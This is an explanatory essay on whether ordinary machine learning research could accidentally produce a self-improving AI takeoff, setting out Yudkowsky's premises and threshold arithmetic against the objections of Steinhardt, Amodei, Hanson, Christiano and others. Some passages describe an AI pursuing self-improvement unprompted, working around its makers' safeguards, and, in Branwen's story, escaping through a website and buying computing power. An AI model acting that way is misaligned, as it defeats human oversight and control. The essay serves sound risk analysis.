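# Accidental takeoff from ordinary machine learning research: arguments for and against

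## What an accidental takeoff would be

An accidental takeoff is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and its builders did not intend this, did not notice it starting, or did not understand it. It would begin with ordinary machine learning research, such as work to improve translation or raise scores on a programming test, whereas most writing about self-improving machines begins with a team that wants to build one. The question is whether ordinary research could produce an opaque, self-improving system that nobody set out to build.

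No AI system has gone through a takeoff, so both sides argue from theory and indirect evidence. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) point out that a machine need not be conscious to reshape the world according to its preferences, and they cite chess programs as a small existing example of goal-directed behaviour without consciousness.

### How training works, and why the result is opaque

Nearly all the AI systems now in the news are neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation that turns an input (a sentence, a photograph) into an output (the next word, a label). What it does depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Programmers supply a layout for the calculation, a collection of data, and an objective, which is a formula for scoring how far the network's outputs fall short of the desired ones. A program, not the programmers, then sets the weights by adjusting them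 repeatedly to make the shortfall smaller.

The smallest possible case shows the whole mechanism. Take a "network" with a single weight w, which multiplies its input by w. The data consist of one example: for the input 2, the right output is 6. The objective is the squared error, (2w − 6)². If w starts at 1, the output is 2 and the error score is 16. The training program works out the slope of the score, meaning how fast it changes as w changes, which here is −16. It then applies the rule

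new weight = old weight − step size × slope

and with a step size of 0.05 the weight moves from 1 to 1.8. The next round takes it to 2.28. After ten rounds it stands at about 2.99, and nobody ever typed in the answer, which is 3.

Training a large model means doing this for many billions of weights at once, on a vast amount of text or images. A language model's objective is at first little more than predicting the next word. The engineers understand every line of the training code, but that code contains nothing about grammar or chess. The finished model may be good at both, and whatever makes it good at them lies somewhere in the weights. Anyone can see that the one-weight network multiplies by three, but the weights of a large model form an enormous table of numbers in which no single entry means anything by itself.

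A system of that kind is opaque, meaning that it works but its makers cannot explain its internal workings. If a system is interpretable, people can read its workings and use them to predict what it will do. A bank's points table for loan applications is interpretable, because a clerk can see that the table deducts twenty points for a missed payment and can say in advance what will happen to an applicant who missed two. In a conversation that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California recorded and published (MIRI, 2014), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk at the institute, remarked that the makers of an opaque system can report that it recognised the last thousand cats, but cannot look inside and say that it did so because a certain parameter had a certain value.

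Opacity comes in degrees, and researchers have methods for examining a network, such as generating images that excite one part of it most strongly, or training a second, simpler program to read information off its internal states. People disagree about how much these methods reveal. The LessWrong essay *DL towards the unaligned Recursive Self-Optimization attractor* claims that the brain is in many ways more interpretable than current deep learning systems (trained networks with many layers), even though nobody yet understands how the brain learns. People know the learning rule for artificial networks completely, but that helps surprisingly little in understanding the trained network.

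### Takeoff and recursive self-improvement

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A takeoff is fast if it lasts days to months. *Intelligence explosion*, an entry in LessWrong's community wiki, describes an abrupt takeoff in which an AI obtains a great deal of computing power, uses it to try out hundreds of alternative designs for its own decision-making, and so passes from near-human intelligence to superintelligence. A transition that lasted years would still be a takeoff.

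The mechanism most often proposed is recursive self-improvement, in which each improvement to an AI system makes the next one easier to find. Much software improves itself without this recursive effect, and Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, sorts the cases into levels. Self-modification only changes a program's code, as some computer viruses do to escape detection. Self-improvement makes the program better at its task, usually with quickly diminishing returns. Recursive self-improvement makes the program better at improving itself.

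His example of the middle level is an optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster. If it is applied to its own code, it may become perhaps 20 per cent faster. A second round might add 3 per cent, and after a few more rounds the gain is zero. Yampolskiy does not count buying more memory as recursive either, because it makes the system bigger but no better at improving itself, though he would count designing a faster kind of memory.

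Ordinary training is not recursive by the same test. *DL towards the unaligned Recursive Self-Optimization attractor* describes every weight update as a limited form of self-optimization. That is reasonable, but the updates improve the network without changing the procedure that improves it. In the one-weight example above, the tenth round uses exactly the same rule as the first. Training would become recursive only if something it produced also improved the process that improves the network.

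Yampolskiy wrote in 2015 that he knew of no working software that recursively improved itself, and that such software had not been proven possible. He also distinguished direct from indirect recursive self-improvement, a distinction that has become more useful since. In the direct kind the system makes all the changes to itself, while in the indirect kind a team makes them, consisting of either several AI systems or AI systems and human scientists. Yampolskiy was unsure about the mixed team because the humans in it do not improve.

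A seed AI, a term coined by Yudkowsky, is a system built to improve its own design. According to LessWrong's *Seed AI*, such a system would start with minimal intelligence and rewrite its own source code, without human intervention, until it reached or passed human level. The key to success would be creating the right starting conditions, which is a designer's job. The wiki lists organisations that pursued this goal, among them the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was called until 2013. A seed AI is therefore a deliberate project by definition. The idea of a program rewriting its source code also fits neural networks rather badly, because their abilities sit in their weights and not in the code. This is one reason the accidental version needs a separate account.

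### What "accidental" can mean

People use "accidental" for at least three different things, and an argument that disposes of one of them may leave the other two standing.

A takeoff can be unintended even if everyone involved notices and understands it. Suppose a laboratory adopts an AI coding assistant to save its engineers time. The engineers use the saved time to build a better assistant, which saves them more. Their managers can see progress accelerating and explain each step, but nobody meant to start a takeoff.

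A takeoff can also go unnoticed at the start, even when somebody wanted it. For example, a laboratory with a correct theory of how a self-improving system would work might launch forty training runs to try to build one. If one of the systems started improving itself over a weekend while its scores still looked like those of the other thirty-nine, the staff might not find out until the following Thursday. Scientific American reports that AI companies regularly run safety tests to make sure that their systems cannot enter a runaway loop of self-improvement. An unnoticed takeoff would have to escape detection by such tests or begin before anyone ran them.

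Finally, the makers may fail to understand a takeoff that they intended and are watching closely. This could easily happen with the machine described in the subject's founding text, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good wanted people to build the machine soon, and thought that human survival depended on it. He expected it to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" whose behaviour his own theory of the brain would only partly explain, and he declined to guess at the principles of the later machines that earlier ones would design.

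The worst case combines all three, and it is probably what most people imagine when they hear "accidental takeoff". But it also requires the most to be true, and someone who doubts it can still consistently worry about a takeoff that is merely unintended.

### Three scenarios

In scenario A, one trained system starts improving itself. A laboratory trains a network to solve a wide range of problems. Training produces a procedure for getting better at solving problems, because a network with such a procedure scores higher than one without. At some point the system starts applying the procedure to itself. Nobody wrote the procedure, and nobody can find it by reading the network's weights because the network is opaque. In MIRI's transcript, Yudkowsky imagines a dangerous system that starts out as "a big soup of heuristics" (rules of thumb) and later transforms itself into an agent with something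 like beliefs and goals. Scenario A is the most purely accidental of the three, and it also requires the most from the training process.

In Scenario B, a patchwork of components begins to reorganise itself. Luke Muehlhauser, then director of MIRI, guessed in the same conversation that the easiest and fastest route to human-level AI was "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". (A kluge is a clumsy assembly that happens to work.) A present-day version might join a language model to a search engine, a store of notes, a tool for running code, and a controller that decides which part handles what. Engineers may understand each part fairly well, but trouble begins if the controller or the code tool can alter the other parts, and if some alterations make later ones more effective. Muehlhauser offered his kluge only as a quick way to build a capable system, so the claim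 that it would reorganise itself needs a separate argument.

In scenario C, a whole research effort speeds itself up without anyone choosing the pace. AI tools help researchers write code and run experiments, and the experiments lead to better tools. This loop runs through many people and companies, rather than through a single machine that improves itself. It is Yampolskiy's indirect kind of improvement, though his reservation that the human half does not improve weakens as people hand over more of the work. The reason to expect such a loop, according to a 2019 report from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre then at the University of Oxford, is that the tasks that can be automated include those that make up AI research. The report contrasts this distributed process with self-improvement inside "opaque, unitary agents", as in scenario A. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion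 Microeconomics* also treats local and distributed explosions as separate cases.

Scenario C has the most visible beginnings. In *Import AI 455*, a newsletter by a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, Clark (2026) writes that AI tools already speed up human scientists and partially automate research and development. He picks out three skills that AI research depends on: replicating published results, chaining techniques together to solve technical problems, and optimising AI systems. This speedup is not yet a takeoff, and several companies now openly pursue automated AI research, so much of this automation is intended. The rate could still be accidental, because firms decide separately how much to automate and no one sets the overall pace.

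C might turn into A if the distributed effort at some point produced one dominant system. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* rejects the view that today's spread-out research will almost inevitably collapse into a single black box, and says that people are making determined and probably adequate efforts to prevent it.

### Where the question came from

The general idea is older than machine learning as now practised. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, cites Alan Turing in 1951 on machines that would soon outstrip human powers, and Good in 1959 on the mechanism. Good named the mechanism in his 1965 paper. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion"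 would follow. A critic had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because people could already make human brains by having children. Good replied that it would indeed be uneconomical to stop at ordinary intelligence, but that at double the cost the machine could probably be ultraintelligent.

Good's machine was a huge purchase, and Yudkowsky's seed AI was also something a team would set out to make. Participants in a conversation on 27 October 2013, arranged to discuss MIRI's strategy, disagreed about the accidental version. MIRI lists five people: Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the institute; Muehlhauser, its executive director; Holden Karnofsky, co-chief executive of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, a postdoctoral researcher in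 biophysics at Stanford, who now runs Anthropic. Karnofsky wondered whether, by default, somebody would build a powerful AI without knowing how it worked. Yudkowsky thought so, but Steinhardt and Amodei doubted much of the view behind his answer.

MIRI edited and paraphrased the 62-page transcript for clarity and brevity, and to keep some of the content private, so a quotation from it may not match what the speaker said. The accompanying summary of disagreements is more reliable in one respect, because Steinhardt drafted it, Yudkowsky rewrote his own side where he thought it was poorly put, and all five approved the text before MIRI published it.

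Four questions from that dispute are still open. Do machine learning researchers choose systems they can understand, or whatever performs best? Can ordinary training produce a learner that nobody designed? If a system did begin to improve itself, would the gains compound without anyone planning it, or shrink to nothing as they do for the compiler? And would the researchers notice in time to act?

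## The case that it could happen

Most of the case for an accidental takeoff comes from Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI, who made it piece by piece from 2006 onwards. At full strength it has three premises:

1. Capability does not require understanding. Blind search produced human intelligence, and training a neural network is also a search, so researchers could end up with a very capable system without knowing how it works.
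2. Becoming smarter helps with almost any goal. A capable system that pursues goals will therefore try to improve itself, and nobody has to tell it to.
3. Self-improvement has a threshold. Below it improvements die out, and above it they multiply, so a small and ordinary step could start a runaway process.

If all three are true, a team could build a capable system it does not understand, and that system could begin to improve itself. Its capabilities could then grow out of control after a change that looked like all the earlier ones.

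### Capability without understanding

Natural selection produced people without foresight, through mutation, the shuffling of genes and the survival of whatever reproduces best. Yudkowsky (2013) concludes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that a method needs very little sophistication, in principle, to arrive at a design for a human-level mind. He argued this more briefly in the conversation that MIRI published, after Steinhardt objected that a system which blindly repeats whatever worked in the past would not work very well. Yudkowsky replied, "I want to believe that, but the problem is that human brains work." Steinhardt did not accept the example, because he said brains are extremely reflective and hardly any of their decisions come from a single place.

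Natural selection, however, went through between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ organisms before it reached humans, according to a simple estimate that Yudkowsky takes from a 2004 work by Eric Baum. The real number could be far higher, because only planets where the search succeeded have anyone to make the estimate. Programs that imitate evolution can design radio antennas, but in 2013 Yudkowsky thought that a brain like a spider's was far beyond them.

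Training is a much less wasteful search than evolution. It uses the slope of the error to choose each change, instead of trying random changes and keeping the good ones. A language model also learns from a huge store of text that people have already written, which evolution did not have. So the amount of search evolution needed is a poor guide to how much training needs, and the premise does not require anyone to match it.

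Yudkowsky was more interested in cases between evolution and human engineers. Evolution tries an enormous number of designs unintelligently, while computer scientists use their intelligence to choose the very few they try. He argued that an AI much less clever than a computer scientist might still take off, because it could test far more changes than people can and immediately use each improvement to look for the next. Evolution lacked this second advantage, since it did not use the intelligence of *Homo erectus* to choose the next mutation.

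Yudkowsky's paper comes closest to describing an accidental takeoff when it discusses ordinary progress, which keeps producing programs that combine intelligence and amount of search in ways nobody has tried before. He wrote that he had no strong reason not to worry about "random AI designs" of this sort. None had taken off so far, so he gave the next one much less than a 50 per cent chance of doing so, but he thought it much more likely that one of them would take off at some point in the coming decades.

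He used Laplace's rule of succession here, a formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. After n failures and no successes, the rule puts the chance of success on the next attempt at 1/(n + 2). If there have been 98 new combinations so far without a takeoff, the next one has a 1 per cent chance of taking off, but the chance that at least one of the next 99 will is 50 per cent.

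But the rule gives the same answer for anything that has failed to happen 98 times, even if it cannot happen. Yudkowsky presented it as a way of reasoning from ignorance, and he also described a world in which the worry is mistaken. A mouse would probably do no better than chance at redesigning mice. If AI is like that, human researchers will have to make all the improvements until the system is good enough to do real computer science. He guessed that starting a takeoff would require much more than a better compiler but much less than a very fast machine with the mind of the great mathematician John von Neumann.

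The evolutionary precedent is also limited to accidental capability. People learn, practise and pass on discoveries, but as Yudkowsky (2008) acknowledged in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, they have never rewritten the human brain. He thought rewriting itself would be easier for an AI because it is made of software, but that is a separate claim, and evolution provides no example of it.

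Even with those limits, the first premise is the best supported of the three. Engineers already build working systems that they cannot explain. Whether they do so by preference or only because they lack better tools is a separate dispute. In a draft of the same chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that the greatest danger of AI is that people "conclude too early that they understand it".

The premise matters most to scenario A, in which one trained system starts improving itself, because the whole dangerous procedure has to form unseen inside the weights. It also gives some support to scenario B, the patchwork that reorganises itself. Muehlhauser contrasted his "massive kluge" with autopilot software, whose engineers choose an architecture that lets them guarantee how it will behave. If he was right that a kluge is the easiest route to general AI, a team that wants results with the least design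 effort will tend to build something like B. Scenario C, in which a whole research effort speeds itself up, hardly depends on the premise, because it could happen even if everyone understood every step.

### Self-improvement as a useful subgoal

Yudkowsky argues that most goals give whoever holds them a reason to become more capable, a claim he credits to two other writers on AI, Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. In his example, one AI wants to fill space with happy people and another wants to fill it with cheesecakes two hundred metres across. Both need matter and energy, and both will do better if they become smarter. If this is right, an AI that pursues its goals well enough to find out that improvement would help will have a reason to improve itself, even if its programmers never told it to.

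The premise is about systems with goals, and ordinary training does not obviously produce them. In the transcript, Karnofsky asked whether somebody would build an AI, not know how it worked, and tell it to optimise the world. Yudkowsky replied that nobody would give that order. They would build the AI without knowing how it worked, and eventually it would turn the world into paperclips. He said such a system could start as a "big soup of heuristics" and later turn itself into an agent. Steinhardt disagreed at once, and Amodei confirmed that he did too. Yudkowsky gave no mechanism for the transformation, and the other two gave no reason why it could not happen.

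Earlier in the conversation, Yudkowsky had said he worried about a mass of evolving programs that nobody understands, some of which occasionally break out of their test environment. Amodei doubted that Google would build such a thing, if only because it would be bad design. Yudkowsky conceded that very few modern algorithms fitted the description, and the only example he could name was Eurisko, a program from around 1980 that modified its own rules of thumb. He was content with the statistical learning of 2013 at its existing level of power, but said he would be much more worried about the same algorithms on a computer the size of the moon.

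His argument for expecting AIs to have goals was that people and AIs would build advanced AI together, and he asked how an AI without goals could have design goals. Steinhardt answered that programmers already had software to assist them, and Amodei mentioned compilers. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a news article about recursive self-improvement, describes newer coding agents that respond to engineers' requests, while the engineers organise, direct and evaluate the wider effort. These agents fall somewhere between the two positions, because they pursue goals but people set those goals one request at a time.

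A system with a goal won't necessarily try to improve itself, even if improvement would help. A chess program would win more games with twice the hardware, but it never tries to get more because it searches only over chess moves. Yudkowsky accepted that Deep Blue, the machine that beat Garry Kasparov, was harmless because it reasoned only about the board and was too weak to reason beyond it. The premise therefore applies to systems that plan over actions in the wider world, including changes to their own design. Whether ordinary training would produce such a system without anyone intending it is a question about learned optimizers, which are trained networks that run a search nobody programmed.

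The same theory also suggests a limit on self-improvement. Yudkowsky expects almost any goal-directed system to avoid changes to its code that would alter its goals. An opaque system that cannot predict what its modified self would pursue therefore has a reason to leave its design alone. It could still get more hardware or run faster, but the limit applies most strongly to deep redesign, which scenario A usually involves.

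Scenario A needs this premise in full. Scenario B needs only one part, such as the controller, to pursue goals, provided that part can alter the others. Scenario C does not need the premise, because companies supply the motive. The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion* argues that an intelligence explosion becomes far more probable if companies decide to automate AI research, and that all signs suggest they will.

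### The threshold

In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called getting power from atoms "moonshine". Nine years later a pile of uranium and graphite bricks in Chicago sustained a chain reaction. In his 2008 chapter Yudkowsky used this history to suggest that an AI might make a huge jump in intelligence after reaching a critical threshold, and in 2013 he added numbers to the comparison.

The important number for a nuclear pile is the multiplication factor, k. It is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron sets free by splitting atoms. For AI, k is the average number of further improvements that one improvement sets off. If k is 0.5, one improvement leads on average to half an improvement, which leads to a quarter, and so on. The total, including the first, is

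1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 2

Starting from one improvement, the total for any k below 1 is 1/(1 − k), which is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. If k is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. Over many rounds, a small difference in k around 1 has a large effect. After 1,000 rounds, the latest round contains about 0.00004 of an improvement if k is 0.99 and about 21,000 improvements if k is 1.01.

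Yudkowsky expected an "intelligence fizzle" if k is below 1. If k is slightly above 1, he expected "combustion", a gradual acceleration of the whole economy that gives people some chance to react. An "explosion" requires k well above 1 and a system that can reinvest its gains quickly, for instance by rewriting its own software without waiting for a new chip factory.

Enrico Fermi, who ran the Chicago experiment, was working with a very small margin. According to Yudkowsky's account, which draws on Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb, Fermi had calculated that the pile would reach k = 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium bricks. His team inserted rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, as they added the 57th layer. On 2 December 1942 they began to pull out a rod six inches at a time, and the neutron count rose and levelled off after each step. At 3:25 pm Fermi ordered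 the rod pulled out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the count would keep rising. It did, doubling every two minutes until he shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

Fermi's k was 1.0006. At that value the neutron count takes about 1,155 rounds to double, so a doubling time of two minutes means that rounds averaged about a tenth of a second. The average was that long only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons come late, from the decay of the fragments of split atoms. Without them, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. Yudkowsky estimates that if the immediate neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

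A sceptic can cite Fermi's pile as evidence against accidental takeoff, because Fermi knew roughly where the threshold was, approached it in small steps, and had the means to stop. Yudkowsky agrees with this account but takes it as a warning. If Fermi had simply kept stacking bricks to see what would happen, he would have endangered students at the University of Chicago. AI researchers, in Yudkowsky's view, are closer to that position, because nobody has a theory that predicts how much a given change will add to a system's intelligence. An AI system could also be harder to stop than a reactor, since a system with goals might look for a way around its makers' safeguards, whereas uranium does not push the cadmium rod back out.

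All this describes what a threshold would be like if AI had one. It is not evidence that AI has one, and Yudkowsky says in a footnote that he is not arguing by analogy. His main evidence is human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from earlier apes to *Homo erectus*, so improvements in intelligence do not seem to have become drastically harder to find. He and Nate Soares of MIRI extend the point in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the website of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They observe that a human brain has much the same parts as a chimpanzee's and is three or four times larger. Humans have no special engineering module that explains why only they have been to the moon, and a series of small changes produced a very large gap in ability between the two species.

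That is some evidence for thresholds in what a mind can do, but it looks weaker now. According to a note to the same page, language models grew about a thousandfold in four years, based on an unofficial estimate for GPT-4. That growth equals five successive fourfold enlargements, none of which set off a takeoff. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that nobody knows where the threshold is or what it consists of. They also concede that language and science, which may have made part of the difference for humans, might not act as thresholds for AI, because AI systems had some knowledge of both from the start.

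A large gap between two levels of ability does not show that anyone will cross it in one leap. The LessWrong post *How far can AI jump* argues that human-level AI would be a great leap if somebody invented it tomorrow, but that this is only evidence that nobody will. Steady growth can also look like a jump from outside. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* imagines an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 produces a paper in a minor journal, and the rise from 66 to 200 transforms society, although the growth rate is the same in both years. Such a surprise would matter a good deal, but it would not mean that k had passed 1.

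The comparison has two more weaknesses, both arithmetical. First, k counts improvements without weighing them by size. Neutrons are interchangeable, but the optimising compiler in Yampolskiy's example gained perhaps 20 per cent in its first round and 3 per cent in its second. Measured by size of gain, its k is about 0.15. Even a process that finds slightly more improvements in every round will come to a halt if each is half as large as those in the round before. For AI, k has to measure the value of improvements as well as their number, and a takeoff would require it to stay above 1 as the easy discoveries run out. Economists' estimates of the returns to research bear on whether it would.

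The second weakness is that improvement may still be slow when k is above 1. If each round of improvement needs a two-month training run and k is 1.01, one doubling takes about 70 rounds, or nearly twelve years. At k = 2, it takes two months. A takeoff within days or months therefore requires either a k far above 1 or very short rounds, and somebody who accidentally crossed the threshold by a small margin would have neither.

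The third premise is the weakest because its defenders have no measurement of k for any AI system, only a comparison with apes and an analogy that its author says is not an argument. The other two premises could both be true and lead to nothing worse than an opaque system that tries to improve itself and makes little progress. All three scenarios need k to pass 1, but k covers different things in each. In A it covers only what a single system finds out about itself, while in C it covers everything that researchers and their tools find together, which makes a high value much easier to reach.

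C is also much less safe than A below the threshold. When k is 0.9, the process in A stops, but in C the researchers keep working, and if each of their discoveries leads to nine more, progress settles at ten times its old pace. This is not a runaway, but a laboratory could drift into it without planning to.

### The case after deep learning

Earlier versions of the argument often assumed a seed AI, which fits neural networks badly, and critics asked why MIRI had given self-improvement so much attention. One of them, Richard Ngo, pressed Yudkowsky on the point in 2021, and Soares and Bensinger replied to him in 2022 in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* They defended MIRI's focus but conceded that the big lesson of the previous decade was that people might "fumble their way" to an artificial general intelligence that could do extraordinary things before it did much self-improvement.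 It might, for example, master nanotechnology before it understood itself.

If people can fumble their way to a powerful system, an accident is easier, and the first premise is stronger than it was in 2013, when Yudkowsky had to argue from evolution. But recursion then matters less, and so do the second and third premises, because the system could become dangerous through ordinary training alone. Soares and Bensinger still thought it plausible that people could set the first general reasoners to work on their own architecture and get a large boost, and they expected a system in the middle of improving itself to be even harder to understand.

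Yudkowsky and Soares's book describes modern AI as grown, not crafted, because engineers run the process that produces the system but do not design what comes out. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they say that a fast takeoff through self-improvement is decently likely, but that their case requires only that AI systems keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people, whether quickly or slowly. One possible threshold in their account is a feedback loop of AIs building smarter AIs. Another is a missing ability, such as long-term memory, that makes everything else work once somebody supplies it. The two best-known defenders of the argument therefore no longer rest their conclusion on its most doubtful premise, and accidental takeoff is now one of several ways they think things could go wrong.

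The fullest account of scenario A is a short story by Gwern Branwen, *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*. He presents it as an attempt to imagine a takeoff that uses only known kinds of neural network and known effects of scale. A researcher starts a routine experiment, an automated search for better learning programs, because a reviewer has asked for error bars. The system makes a slightly better choice than usual, perhaps the equivalent of one line of code, and the improvements begin to compound. It then learns to solve a whole class of problems in a new way. Nobody is watching, and the change would have looked like an ordinary bump on the graphs anyway. The system then forms a concept of itself, gets out through a badly written website, and starts buying computing power.

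The takeoff in the story is accidental: the researcher did not intend it, does not notice it and could not have explained it. Unlike in most fiction on the subject, each step has a recognisable source in machine learning research, which answers the objection that nobody can describe how such a takeoff would happen. A sequence of events that can be described can still be very unlikely. If this one had only five steps, each with an even chance of happening, the whole sequence would occur about 3 per cent of the time, and Branwen also has his system get lucky several times. He gives it one ability that he treats as a later invention, which is that it keeps updating its own weights as it works and retains the changes. He notes that the systems of the early 2020s discarded such changes at the end of each episode.

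## The case that it is implausible

The case against accidental takeoff comes from machine learning researchers, a roboticist, two economists and a law professor, among others. They were mostly answering different claims, and they do not all agree. Some expect no intelligence explosion at all, while others expect one that comes from a whole industry rather than a single machine. Several of their arguments count heavily against scenario A, in which one trained system starts improving itself, but have little bearing on scenario C, in which a research effort speeds itself up.

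### Blind assembly and robustness

Steinhardt objected to blindly assembled systems on engineering grounds. In MIRI's transcript, he said that such a system "just wouldn't function" without any check on its robustness. The world keeps changing, and a program that relies on one web address fails when the address changes. It will fail in many similar ways long before it is clever enough to be dangerous.

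Yudkowsky offered the human brain as a counterexample, and he and Steinhardt disagreed about how robust brains are. Steinhardt said that you can cut out any part of a brain and the rest keeps working. Yudkowsky said that brains break all the time, as in schizophrenia. Even if Steinhardt is right, the robustness of brains doesn't help his case much, because no engineer designed it. If natural selection can produce a robust system without a plan, training might too.

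Amodei suggested that a large share of the AIs that could end the world would first make some crude mistake about how the world works and fail before they became a threat, so safety and competence would tend to go together. Yudkowsky agreed that a safe system has to work, but not that a working system has to be safe. He argued that false beliefs get corrected because a system that thinks, for example, that things fall upward soon fails, but that nothing corrects a goal in the same way. His example was an AI that makes people happy because happy people smile, until it finds a way to produce smiles directly. Steinhardt called such an AI extraordinarily dysfunctional, and Amodei thought its goal weirdly brittle. Yudkowsky replied that the AI had achieved its goal both before and after the change, and that only the programmers had been wrong about what the goal was.

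That exchange was about goals, but the objection is stronger when applied to self-improvement. Yudkowsky himself said that every self-modification is a potentially critical failure. If each blind change had a 1 per cent chance of wrecking the system, the system would have about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 changes and less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving 500. A runaway process would therefore need some way to test changes and undo the bad ones. Programmers do this routinely by keeping old versions of their code, but a patchwork that starts reorganising itself (scenario B) would have to acquire this ability somehow.

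The objection has not held up as a general claim about opaque systems, though. Large neural networks work even though nobody can interpret them. Testing and debugging them gives their makers some reason to find out how they work, but a network can pass many tests without anyone finding out.

### Complexity and deliberate effort

Complicated machines usually take many people a long time to build. In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*, an essay on the website Robohub, the roboticist Rodney Brooks calls it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI appearing within the next few hundred years. He thinks people confuse real advances in one part of AI with "the enormity and complexity of building sentient volitional intelligence". *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces a similar argument from LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. Worrying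 today about the alignment of superhuman AI, he says, is like worrying about the safety of turbojets in 1920 (the first jet aircraft flew in 1939).

Both remarks are about how far off the technology is, not about accidents, but they can easily be extended into an argument against accidental takeoff. If a machine needs generations of deliberate work, nobody will produce it as a by-product of trying to improve translation.

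Many machine learning researchers held something like this view a decade ago. Grace (2017), of the research project AI Impacts, sorted 74 researchers' answers to a question about what people misunderstand when they worry about AI. She tentatively paraphrased their main complaint as being that AI did well on a few precisely specified problems and often failed on slight variations of them. In her paraphrase, building an AI that could go out into the world and live successfully as a rat seemed wildly ambitious, and nobody knew how to make a general AI at all.

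That part of the argument has become less convincing. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, writes that it is now very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers would confidently say will stay beyond AI for long. He remembers how averse academics were to such speculation at a 2017 meeting in Asilomar, where a stranger opened by asking him when he thought the intelligence explosion would happen.

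MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) grants that Brooks is excellent at dispelling myths about current AI, but says he scarcely engages with the arguments of Bostrom and others who worry about it. His use of the word "sentient" is one sign of this, since a takeoff does not require consciousness. A stronger objection is that Brooks and LeCun both picture engineers drawing up a design. In 1920 nobody knew how to design a turbojet, so there were none. Nobody today could write down the design of a good translation network either, but such networks exist because training searches for the design.

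Training produces abilities that raise the score, and only when the data and computing power allow. Part of Brooks's point therefore still holds. A general procedure for self-improvement is complicated, and it will not appear in a network unless something in the training rewards it. *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun* reports a further reason for doubt. LeCun does not think that current language models, which produce text one fragment at a time, are the way to superhuman intelligence. If he is right, an accident with today's methods is less likely, though the methods that replace them may be just as opaque.

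### Weaker versions first

In 2013, Karnofsky thought that people would get many chances to test and learn before they faced a dangerous AI system, though he did not claim that such a system was impossible. He complained that people in the discussion kept assuming a moment when somebody must get an AI's goals exactly right and switch it on. He preferred to wait until researchers could experiment on an actual AI in a laboratory, instead of working from pure theory. According to MIRI's summary, he expected more advanced AI tools to help with the hardest safety problems.

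Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was trying to build general AI, made much the same argument in 2010, in a blog post on what he called the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea". He wanted to build early systems at roughly the level of a toddler and study their behaviour, and he expected those experiments to produce a useful theory of machine ethics.

In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argued from the history of technology that progress usually consists of many small innovations, which firms sell, copy and leak to one another. One project would therefore rarely get far ahead of the rest. On this view, when a system started to improve itself, other systems would be nearly as good, and its rivals and owners would have seen something similar before.

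*Takeoff speeds*, a 2018 essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, gives the argument its most general form. Before anyone has an AI that is excellent at improving itself, people will already be using one that is mediocre at it. Christiano also answered Yudkowsky's main evidence for a threshold, the gap between chimpanzees and humans. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, and the ability to do science came late, as a side effect. AI developers, by contrast, try to make their systems useful at every stage, so they should pick up the same gains gradually.

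Christiano's "slow takeoff" is fast by ordinary standards. He defined it as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, several times faster than the world economy has ever grown. Everyone would notice it, but it could easily happen without anyone intending it.

Brooks and LeCun are also skeptics. In a 2017 essay on why people make bad predictions about AI, Brooks expected merely annoying machines to arrive well before murderous ones. Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make when they predict the future* (2017) describes his dislike of "Hollywood scenarios", in which a sudden takeover takes everyone by surprise. Lokad, a software company whose blog defends LeCun, objects that the doomsday scenario requires general AI to arrive at a definite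 moment.

The arithmetic of the multiplication factor k supports these sceptics. If a laboratory's k rises from 0.5 to 0.9, each discovery yields ten improvements in total instead of two, and the laboratory ought to notice. It could therefore detect a gradual approach to the threshold, just as Fermi could from rising neutron counts. A takeoff could go unnoticed only if k jumped from well below 1 to above it, or if the laboratory didn't track its improvements.

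Yudkowsky replied that if 1,000 draws from a barrel produced no failures, he would trust the next draw from that barrel to fail less than one time in 1,000. But he argued that a system that has become much more capable faces situations it never met in testing, so its next trial is like a draw from a different barrel. He said he would be much more optimistic if he expected a series of AI disasters, each somewhat larger than the last, that people could plot on neat charts, but he did not expect one. He also thought development might go too fast for anyone to use the better tools that Karnofsky was waiting for.

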